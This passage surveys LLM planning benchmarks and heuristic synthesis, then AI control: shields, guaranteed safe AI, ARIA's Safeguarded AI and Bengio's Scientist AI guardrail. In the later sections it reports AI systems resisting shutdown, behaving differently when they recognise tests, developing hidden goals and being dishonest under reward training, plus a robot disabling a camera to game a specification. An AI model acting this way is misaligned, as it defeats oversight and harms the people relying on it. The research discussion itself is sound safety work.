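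The totals also depend heavily on which domains the researchers chose. These are the results by domain from the 2025 version:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange towers of blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches, some for children with allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
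| Floortile: robots paint a pattern on a floor | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic: a lift carries passengers | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Rovers: planetary rovers collect samples and images | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sokoban: push boxes to their places | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Transport: vehicles deliver packages | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |

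GPT-5 and LAMA solved almost the same number of tasks overall (205 and 204). GPT-5 solved more in Childsnack and Spanner (83 to 33), while LAMA solved more in the other six domains (171 to 122). If two more domains like Rovers had replaced Childsnack and Spanner, LAMA would have solved far more tasks than GPT-5.

Spanner shows why the results differ so much. A worker walks down a one-way corridor to a gate, picking up spanners that can each tighten only one nut. The obvious strategy is to pick up every spanner. A planner that uses the delete relaxation has trouble finding this strategy, because in the relaxed problem a used spanner stays usable and one is enough for all the nuts. The relaxation therefore gives the planner little reason to pick up a second, and once the worker has walked past the others, the task is impossible. GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner tasks. LAMA did better than GPT-5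 in Rovers and Sokoban, where no such simple rule is enough.

The language models also needed far more computing power. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes or more of graphics-processor memory, whereas LAMA ran with 8 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The runs cost about $100 in total for GPT-5 and $9 for DeepSeek R1. GPT-5 always answered within half an hour. DeepSeek R1 took longer on a few disguised tasks, and its answers to those were all wrong.

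### Replacing the names

Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the files with a random string to test how much the language models relied on familiar words. This renaming doesn't change a classical planner's computation. With the random names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek R1 about two-fifths fewer (93, down from 157), but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more tasks in Blocksworld, Rovers, Spanner and Transport when the names were removed. Part of the difference is probably chance, since the model had only one attempt per task. It also used many more reasoning tokens on the tasks without names, so it may have worked through them more carefully.

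Random names don't fully prevent a language model from using what it remembers. Corrêa and colleagues found signs that the model recognised some domains despite the new names. This is plausible because renaming leaves a domain's structure intact. Blocksworld still has four actions that fit together in a distinctive way, and a model trained on thousands of pages about it may recognise it and apply a known strategy. A high score with random names is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning from the description alone than it first appears, and previously unpublished domains are a better test.

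In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the symbols in Blocksworld and left the problems otherwise unchanged. The proportion of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all of them replaced. The language model never declined to answer, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions. It could write at most 2,048 tokens per answer, which leaves little room for reasoning, so these percentages are a poor guide to how well Gemini 3.1 Pro would do.

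Debnath and colleagues also found that the additive heuristic, h-add, predicted the length of the shortest plan very well, with a mean rank correlation of 0.93 over three domains. Someone who wants to send easy problems to a language model and hard ones to a planner could use h-add to estimate how hard a problem is for the planner. However, h-add doesn't change when the names in the problem change, and the language model's success depends on those names.

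Misleading names can reduce planning success more than random ones. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a language model to invent names that would make other language models fail, and report that these names can reduce planning success by over 70%.

### Long plans and short plans

Several of the language models' valid plans in the 360-task study had more than 500 actions. One wrong action makes a plan invalid, so plans this long require a very low error rate. If errors were independent, a language model with a 1% chance of error per action would produce a valid 500-action plan less than 1% of the time. To succeed half the time, its error rate would have to be about one in 700 actions.

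A valid plan can still be wasteful. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, studied plan length at Google DeepMind, using the company's own Gemini 3 Pro. They chose Blocksworld problems whose shortest plan a formula can give. Certain target blocks, each in a different tower, must end up in a single new tower. If d(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b, and there are n targets, the shortest plan has

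2 × (sum of all d(b)) + 2 × (n − 1)

actions. Moving a block takes two actions, every covering block has to move to the table once, and every target except the bottom one has to move once. For three targets covered by two, zero and four blocks, this gives 2 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 16.

Bohnet and colleagues conclude that Gemini tracked the shortest possible plan length "with near-perfect precision" and outperformed LAMA on complex problems, but their detailed results are less impressive. Gemini solved about 58% of the problems with a growing number of targets, and only 21% with the shortest plan. When each tower contained two targets, it still solved about 58%, but only 10% optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

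LAMA ran into trouble at about 25 targets. An optimal planner solved none of the tasks, but it had only 60 seconds for each. The comparison with planners is also less telling than it looks, because these problems have a simple solution (uncover the targets, then stack them) that a short hand-written program could follow perfectly. Gemini's achievement was to find that method from the description and carry it out over a long plan. (Bohnet and colleagues also credit language models in the earlier study with valid plans of up to 1,194 steps, but that figure is the length of LAMA's longest Blocksworld plan.)

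### Acting step by step and recognising impossible goals

A language model that controls a real system can look at the state between actions, which should make the task easier. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested this with 50 tasks described in plain language, ten of them impossible. A hidden PDDL model determined what each action did. In one version, the language model wrote a complete plan. In the other, it used tools to inspect the state or act, and any action whose preconditions were false ended the attempt.

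The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing a plan but at most 40% by acting. Acting can't be harder in principle, because an agent can read the whole description, write the same kind of plan, and then execute it within the limit on tool calls. Agents usually acted without checking the state first, and most failed attempts ended with an impossible action. Elaborate prompting methods used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request, with no clear gain.

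The language models identified the impossible tasks as unsolvable in under 10% of attempts. A classical planner can prove that a problem has no solution, at least on small problems, by running out of states to search. The four language models in this experiment included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model from early 2025, so newer models might well do better.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, provide one possible explanation for this weakness. They gave 1,040 questions of eight kinds to language models from three families and looked for statistical patterns in which ones each model got right. Two abilities explained the results better than one:

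- operational reasoning, which covers whether an action is possible now, what it would change, and whether a plan works;
- structural enumeration, which covers what can ever be reached from a state and what every plan must pass through.

In the best-fitting statistical model, the probability of a correct answer is the product of two probabilities, one for each ability, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the result is 0.27, and raising the first to 1 only brings it to 0.3. Larger language models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but barely affected structural enumeration. Letting the models record visited states and dead ends in files mostly didn't help either.

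If this also held for the strongest language models, they would keep getting better at writing plans while still failing to notice dead ends and impossible goals. But the largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, and Gemini's results on the competition tasks suggest that conclusions about small models may not apply to the strongest ones.

### Stricter tests

These studies are hard to compare because they use different domains, time limits and definitions of success. Katz, Kokel and colleagues, in *Position: Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argue that much research on planning with language models repeats mistakes that planning researchers had already learned to avoid. They ask researchers to:

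- define the planning problem and its assumptions;
- state what their method guarantees;
- compare it with strong planners that offer the same guarantees;
- check every solution with an independent, reliable validator;
- report the time, memory, language-model calls, retries and tools used;
- test on varied domains, with problems of increasing size and controls for material the models may have seen.

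Corrêa and colleagues followed an earlier version of these guidelines in the 360-task study, and they say they don't claim language models can replace planners. The Blocksworld experiment on plan length falls short of the last guideline because it covers only one, very well-known domain. It also gives the optimal planner only one minute, which is a weak basis for comparison when the language model runs in a data centre.

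### Writing the heuristic instead of the plan

A language model can also write a program that a planner then uses on many tasks. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues argue for this approach at ICAPS 2026, the main planning conference. A language model that writes plans directly has to solve each problem from scratch. Researchers had also tried using a language model inside a search, to suggest next states and recognise goals. Each call is slow, so they had to restrict the search severely, and it lost its guarantees. Katz and colleagues prefer to call the language model only while building the planner, and to test and maintain the code it writes like other software. Their position paper reports no experiments of its own.

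The results come from other groups, above all from the team behind the 360-task study. At the NeurIPS conference in 2025 they presented a simple version of the method, described in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025):

1. They give a language model the domain file, two example tasks, and heuristics written for two other domains.
2. It writes 25 heuristics for the new domain as Python code.
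3. A planner tries each heuristic on a set of training tasks.
4. The planner keeps the one that solves the most and uses it for every later task in that domain.

With heuristics written by DeepSeek R1, the planner solved 373 of 720 tasks, compared with 243 with FF's heuristic. The gains were largest in Blocksworld (66 tasks instead of 24) and Spanner (70 instead of 30), but in Floortile it solved only 4 tasks instead of 10. Writing all the heuristics for the study, with several language models, cost about $7. Although the planner was written in Python and slow, it also solved more tasks than the much faster planner Fast Downward did with FF's heuristic. In the chart on Corrêa and colleagues' conference slides, Fast Downward appears to have solved 295 tasks, and DeepSeek R1 only 174 when it wrote the plans itself.

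Trying 25 heuristics and keeping the best is wasteful, because a heuristic's score doesn't show what is wrong with it. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) ask the language model for a heuristic that lets the planner reach the goal without searching. Starting from the initial state, some action must always lead to a state with a lower heuristic value until the planner reaches the goal. A program looks for a state where this fails and gives it to the language model, which writes a new version. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this method generated an average of 3.4 heuristics per run instead of 25, and needed about 11 minutes of testing per domain instead of 206 processor-hours. The heuristics passed on every training task and almost all of the much larger test tasks.

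A language model can also write the whole planner. *GenePlan* (2026) describes programs that GPT-4o improved over many rounds of variation and selection. On a plan-quality scale where 0 means no plan and 1 means the best plan any method found, the programs averaged 0.91, close to the 0.93 of Fast Downward with a 30-minute limit. Removing the names from the PDDL files made it much harder for GPT-4o to write working programs. This dependence on names is less of a problem than in direct planning, because testing reveals a failed program before anyone relies on it.

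### Heuristics with proofs

A bad heuristic from a language model, like any other bad heuristic, can slow the search but can't make a plan invalid. Guaranteeing the shortest plan is harder, because A* needs a heuristic that never overestimates the number of steps left, and successful tests can't prove this for every possible task.

*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by having the language model write a proof along with the code. Both are in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, so the proof applies to the same code that the planner runs. The proof only has to show that the estimate is zero at the goal and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. If a plan has 10 actions that each cost 1, the estimate at its start can then be at most 10, because the actions have to bring it down to zero.

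For Spanner, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the estimate

L + max(0, L − C) + D,

where L is the number of loose nuts, C the number of usable spanners the worker is carrying, and D the distance to the gate. With three loose nuts, no spanners and five steps to go, this is 3 + 3 + 5 = 11, which is also the length of the shortest plan if there are enough spanners along the way. The delete relaxation gives 9, because it needs only one spanner.

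No action lowers this estimate by more than 1. A step forward reduces D by 1. Picking up a spanner increases C by 1, so the number of missing spanners falls by at most 1. Tightening a nut reduces L by 1 and uses up a spanner, so L − C stays the same. If too few usable spanners remain within reach, the heuristic marks the state as a dead end. FF's estimate for such a state would still look normal.

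The proof covers tasks of any size that meet its stated assumptions, for example that no two blocks sit directly on the same block. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before it starts and rejects any task that violates them. One check found an error in the 2023 competition's files, which marked a floor tile as clear although a robot stood on it.

GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic with an accepted proof for each of the 13 domains that Pereira and colleagues tried. On 900 tasks from ten competition domains, LeanPlan found shortest plans for 281, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, found them for 221. On 270 tasks from three domains that had never been public, LeanPlan solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51. The unpublished domains make it unlikely that GPT-5.6 Sol had simply memorised good heuristics. The comparison isn't quite even, because LeanPlan could prepare for each domain with training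 tasks, while Scorpion derives its heuristics from the task it is solving.

The guarantees depend on what the language model writes:

| What the language model writes | Is the plan valid? | Will the system find a plan if one exists? | Is the plan the shortest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan | Only if a checker accepts it | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| A program that outputs plans | Only if a checker accepts them | No guarantee | No guarantee |
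| A heuristic for a greedy search | Yes | Yes, with enough time and memory, unless the heuristic wrongly marks states as dead ends | No guarantee |
| A heuristic with a checked proof, for A* | Yes | Yes, with enough time and memory | Yes |

All of this assumes that the PDDL model is right. If the language model also writes the code that computes what each action does, a mistake in that code can produce invalid plans, and the first "yes" in the third row no longer holds.

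### A learner that accepts new models

Geffner contrasted learners with solvers, which alone could handle a new domain without training. Learners such as DQN and AlphaZero needed new training for each game. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also a product of learning, but it can read a domain file with meaningless names, spend time reasoning, and return a valid plan with hundreds of actions. The ability to take a new model as input therefore no longer separates solvers from learners.

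FF and language models also differ in reliability. FF's behaviour depends only on the structure of the problem, whereas a language model may solve a problem under one set of names and fail under another. If FF runs out of time, an engineer can look at which states it searched and why, but if GPT-5 writes an invalid plan, VAL can identify the first impossible action but not why GPT-5 chose it. VAL needs a written model to do even that, so using a language model as the planner still requires modelling unless the user is willing to act on unchecked plans.

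Language models that write heuristics are closer to the collaboration between learners and solvers that Geffner called for. In LeanPlan, the language model is used once per domain and produces a short program that an engineer can read, along with a proof, which a small piece of trusted software can check.

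## Predictability and control: what an explicit model can guarantee

LeanPlan can guarantee that a plan is the shortest one in the model, but a robot's owner usually wants to know whether the robot will do what they meant without causing harm along the way. An explicit model makes this easier to check, though a correct plan can still have a bad result.

### What a user can do with a model

Suppose a household robot has to take a cup from the kitchen to the study. Going through the hall costs 3, but the hall is narrow and the robot will knock over a vase. Going through the garden costs 5 and breaks nothing. The only goal is that the cup ends up in the study.

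The user can read and edit this goal. To send the cup to the bedroom instead, they change one line and run the planner again. They can also check the plan before the robot moves. A program can apply the plan's actions in order, as VAL does, and list every fact that will have changed by the end. For the hall route, the list has three entries: the robot is in the study, the cup is in the study, and the vase is broken.

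"What if" questions work the same way. The user marks the hall as closed, and the planner returns the garden route at a cost of 5. Comparing the two plans also shows that the robot originally chose the hall because that route's cost is 2 lower. To answer the same questions about a model-free controller such as DQN, the user would have to put it in each situation and watch what it does.

Things can still go wrong in three places, even if the planner itself makes no mistake:

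| Gap | In the example | How someone might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Between the model and the world | The model leaves out a rug that catches the robot's wheels | Compare the model's predictions with the sensor readings |
| Between the stated goal and the intention | The goal doesn't mention the vase | Read the plan and the list of changes |
| Between a correct plan and its execution | The program that runs the plan freezes halfway | Test or verify that program |

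Fixing one of these gaps doesn't fix the others. If the goal leaves out the vase, even a perfect model of the house won't add it, and a program can still freeze when its goal is perfect. The planner found a plan even when the delivery model let a truck be in two places at once, and Remote Agent deadlocked in flight while carrying out a valid plan.

### The price of a vase

With the goal as written, the planner breaks the vase every time, because 3 is less than 5. The user can prevent this by adding "vase intact" to the goal, which rules out the hall. Or they can add a penalty *p* for breaking the vase. The total for the hall is then 3 + *p*, so the planner chooses the garden if *p* is greater than 2.

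The two corrections behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose the user sets the price at 10:

| Situation | "Vase intact" in the goal | Price of 10 for breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| The garden route costs 5 | Garden, cost 5 | Garden, cost 5 |
| Snow raises the garden route to 20 | Garden, cost 20 | Hall, cost 13 |
| The garden door is locked | No plan | Hall, cost 13 |

A penalty is probably suitable for a cheap vase, but a child standing in the hall calls for a prohibition. The penalty *p* needed to keep the robot out of the hall also depends on how likely the robot is to knock the vase over. If it does so on only a quarter of its trips, the expected cost of the hall is 3 + *p*/4, and the planner avoids the hall only when *p* exceeds 8.

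The planner's mistake is at least consistent, and anyone who reads the list of changes can find it before the robot sets off. But they can find it only if the model includes the vase. Otherwise, "vase broken" never appears on the list, and no goal can include it.

A house contains thousands of breakable things, so the user might prefer a general rule, such as a penalty for every change the goal doesn't require. The rule would protect the vase, but it would also discourage the robot from wiping up a spill on its way. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) mention even broader rules, such as that an AI should have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world, and acknowledge that these also have difficulties.

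Another shortcut is to specify something easier to measure than the harm itself. Suppose the rule is that the hall camera must never record a broken vase, and the robot can switch the camera off at a cost of 1. The lowest-cost plan is then to switch off the camera and go through the hall, for a total of 4. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary circumstances can stop tracking it once a system optimises against the measure, so a better planner needs a more accurate specification.

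### Plans that surprise people

A plan can match both the world and the user's intentions and still surprise people who know the model, because they may not have worked out what follows from it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but someone who has learned them can't predict AlphaZero's moves.

A user's model may also differ from the robot's. Suppose the garden route has a cost of 5 and another safe route, through the dining room, has a cost of 6. The user doesn't know that someone has repaired the garden door. They think it still sticks, which would raise the cost of the garden route to 8, so they expect the robot to use the dining room. When it goes through the garden, they wonder what is wrong with it.

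*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) measures this kind of surprise by calculating costs in the observer's model of the robot. A plan is explicable if its cost in that model equals, or is close to, the cost of the model's best plan. In the user's model, the garden route costs 8 and the best plan costs 6, so the difference is 2.

An earlier paper with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), describes two ways the robot can respond. In explicable planning, the robot accepts a worse plan that fits the observer's expectations. Here it would take the dining-room route, which is 1 unit worse than the optimal route. In model reconciliation, it keeps its plan and corrects the observer's model, here by telling the user about the repaired door. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as a model update that makes the robot's optimal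 plan optimal in the person's model too. The two models might also differ on the robot's battery or which lamps are on, but the robot can leave those facts out because they don't affect the choice of route.

The definition assumes that the observer always works out the best plan. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* concedes that people aren't perfectly rational, but says that studies have still found such explanations useful. The robot also has to know what the person believes. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) points out that earlier methods assumed this knowledge, and proposes that the robot learn about the person's model from their responses. A more awkward problem is that the robot's own model may be wrong. If the door still sticks, the robot will talk the user out of a correct belief.

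### Shielding a learned controller

A learned controller may have no plan to inspect, but a program can still check each of its actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed computing such a program, called a shield, from a specification in temporal logic, a language for stating what must always or never happen. The shield needs a model of what the specification mentions, but not of everything the controller does.

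Suppose the robot works along a corridor with a charger at one end and has a battery that holds 10 units. Moving one cell uses one unit, or two if the wheels slip. Waiting away from the charger uses one. The specification is that the robot must never run out of power away from the charger. To find the safe actions, a program can work backwards:

1. Start with all the states in which the robot still has power or is at the charger.
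2. Remove every state in which each available action might lead to a state outside the set.
3. Repeat until no more states drop out.

The remaining states are those from which the robot can always stay safe, whatever its wheels do. An action is safe if all its possible outcomes are among these states. In this example, a robot *d* cells from the charger needs at least 2*d* units of battery to guarantee its return. A step further away can use 2 units, and the robot then needs 2(*d* + 1) to get back, so the shield allows that step only if the battery has at least 2*d* + 4 units.

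When the robot is two cells out with 6 units left, it may wait or turn back, but the shield blocks another step outwards. The trip home from three cells out could take 6 units, and the robot might have only 4 left. A check that looked only one move ahead would allow the step, because the robot would still have units left after it.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. It can give the learner a list of safe actions before each decision, or let the learner choose and intervene only when the choice would violate the specification. Either placement can be used during training, when the learner tries many actions to see what happens. The learner can still search for the best policy among the actions that the shield allows.

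With the shield, the robot in this example has to turn back after three cells, even if its wheels never slip. Without it, the robot could go four cells out and four back, and it would get home as long as its wheels slipped no more than twice. If they slip on 10% of moves, that trip succeeds about 96% of the time. Someone has to decide whether stranding the robot on about one trip in 26 is acceptable.

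The guarantee also assumes that a move never uses more than 2 units, which a thick carpet could make false. This shield protects only the battery, so it does not stop the learner from breaking vases.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to provide guarantees of this kind for much more capable AI systems. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world and how uncertain those effects are;
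- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands. Ideally the verifier produces a proof certificate, which ARIA's *Funded projects* describes as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. Finding the proof may take an enormous search, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it. People therefore need to trust only the checker, not the system that found the proof.

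The proposal covers a range of designs, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide:

| Component | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Formal rules that cover all the important safety properties |
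| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

Unlike the reward in reinforcement learning, a safety specification must be something the system can satisfy completely. One possible specification is to keep the probability of a serious injury below one in a million. Once the system meets it, lowering the probability further gains nothing, whereas a system that maximises an unlimited reward can always gain more. Dalrymple and colleagues think that societies should ideally set the acceptable level of risk by collective deliberation.

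Their case against relying on tests begins with ChatGPT, whose developers evaluated it for months, yet users got around its restrictions within a day of its release. Tests also cover only the conditions in which they take place, and an AI that can recognise a test might behave differently during it. They suggest, for example, that a car which drives a million miles without an intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. This overstates what the test shows, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure.

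They also compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but nobody can anticipate what a general-purpose AI will encounter as well as an engineer can anticipate the loads on a bridge.

### Can anyone model the open world?

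Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated for an adequate model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps, the system meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only about 37% for 1,000. The formula shows how a guarantee weakens over time, but someone still has to estimate ε, which is hard because the estimate has to account for surprises.

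They also argue that an AI capable of overpowering humanity would need to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so if that danger is real, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a model can be accurate enough for planning without being adequate for a safety guarantee. MuZero's model, for example, is good enough for superhuman play, but people can't read it and it predicts poorly for unfamiliar strategies. A harmful plan also needs a model that is accurate only along one path, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong.

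Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least has them written down. This is the best of the three replies. The missing advisory in the ACAS X demonstration supports it, because it came from a written assumption about pilots.

Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should list the things a person might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier should check every one. This keeps the model readable, but if the list is too broad, almost nothing can be proved. For example, if the model allows a person to step in front of a household robot at any moment, it may be impossible to prove that the robot will never touch anyone unless it stands still.

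### Harms that are hard to specify

A specification for a chatbot might forbid harmful advice, but whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next. People also disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that such specifications are difficult to write, and recommend first proving narrower properties, such as that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain pathogens. Engineers can specify safe behaviour for a whole self-driving car even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

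Learning the specification from people is another option, but the same behaviour can fit several sets of preferences. An owner who always walks through the garden may be protecting the vase or may just like the garden, and seeing the same walk more times won't show which. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates conflict. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. That is a fair reply to someone who trains an AI on a reward function, but it doesn't make the specification easier to write.

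Critics can also object that a proof applies only to the model. The verification of ACAS X, for example, covered approximations of the real software. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending the proofs to sensors and processors, and monitoring whether the model's assumptions hold while the system runs. In their self-driving example, a car that leaves the conditions covered by its model switches to a backup system with fewer rules and weaker assumptions.

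### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these tools through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. The programme's original thesis, from early 2024, was that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and that successful demonstrations would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

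In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without ARIA's help. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work went to modelling and verification tools instead. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

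ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Proofs are more promising for software than for a power grid, because a program is itself a precise object, whereas a model of the grid has to include weather, ageing equipment and people. As a precedent, Ammann cites HACMS, a US defence research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, on systems that included a manned helicopter. Such proofs used to take too much human effort for large systems, and Ammann's programme is betting that AI can do most of the work. People would still have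 to audit the specifications and assumptions, and the stated goal could still differ from the intended one.

The new focus also leaves the original question largely open. A verified firewall can keep an AI agent out of a computer, but it can't guarantee how the agent will use the access it has.

### Agents with undeclared goals

The language-model agents of 2026 don't have a separate goal and world model that a user could inspect. A user can read the instructions given to an agent, but its behaviour also depends on what it learned in training, and no program can list the effects the agent expects its actions to have. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. They think it comes from imitating human writing, which is full of human drives,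 and from rewarding answers that people approve of. They cite, among other evidence, experiments in which AI systems resisted being shut down when their stated objectives were incomplete. An incomplete goal also makes the household robot break the vase, but the user can find that omission by reading the robot's plan.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced Scientist AI, a proposal by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio for an AI with general intelligence but neither goals of its own nor the means to act on them. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, is developing it. The core of Scientist AI is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true.

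The training data distinguish between a fact and somebody's claim. If an author writes that a bridge is safe, the data record that the author wrote this. The predictor must treat "the bridge is safe" as one possible explanation for the claim, along with others, such as that the author wanted to sell the bridge. The predictor is meant to learn from what people write without learning to imitate them.

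Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, because the predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. A prediction that a bank will fail, for example, might cause a panic that makes the bank fail. If training rewarded predictions that came true after publication, it could favour a predictor that causes such panics.

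Before the system acts or gives an answer, separate code called a guardrail queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the system goes ahead and if it does nothing. The guardrail blocks the action if going ahead raises the log-odds of harm, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by more than a set threshold. With natural logarithms and a threshold of 0.5, it blocks an action that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, because the log-odds rise by 0.70. It allows an action that raises the probability from 40% to 50%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.41. The rule is strict about rare harms but can allow large increases in the probability of harms that are already likely.

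### How unlikely is a dangerous predictor?

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

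The argument that R is small assumes that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a plot can succeed only if the predictor wrongly classifies 30 separate steps as safe, and random errors point in the required direction half the time. The chance that all 30 do so is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. C should also be small, because training contains no signal that favours harmful outcomes.

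These are arguments rather than measurements, and the example depends heavily on the answers being independent. A single misconception about a chemical could make all 30 wrong. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to what the available data support, so their result doesn't cover hazards that the data don't show. They also specify what the software that separates claims from facts must achieve, but don't supply a finished algorithm for it.

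Another worry is that a capable predictor might develop hidden goals anyway. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would have to either maintain a coordinated pattern of errors, which training penalises, or reveal its aims in the explanations the system can produce for its answers. They concede that a network might have knowledge it can't express in words.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. An answer is honest if the agent considers it the most probable one, and truthful if it is correct. Rewarding true answers may not train honesty, even though a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent is truthful whenever it is honest. An agent that has learned to give whatever answer earns the reward would do equally well in training, and might be dishonest elsewhere. This argument concerns agents, and Bengio claims that his training method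 doesn't create one. The disagreement is therefore about whether learning from fixed data, without rewards for consequences, is enough to keep goals from forming.

Even if the guarantee holds, it covers only the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) recommends the predictor for monitoring frontier AI systems, but says that its argument doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. Critics doubt that the predictor can be ready in time, given how fast other AI is advancing and how much money is being spent on it.

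*AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the predictor as one safeguard among several. If an agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the predictor estimates the benefits, harms and uncertainty, and partly independent controls also check the proposal. If two checks each miss 1% of dangerous patches and their errors are independent, together they miss one in 10,000, but checks trained on the same data may well miss the same patches.
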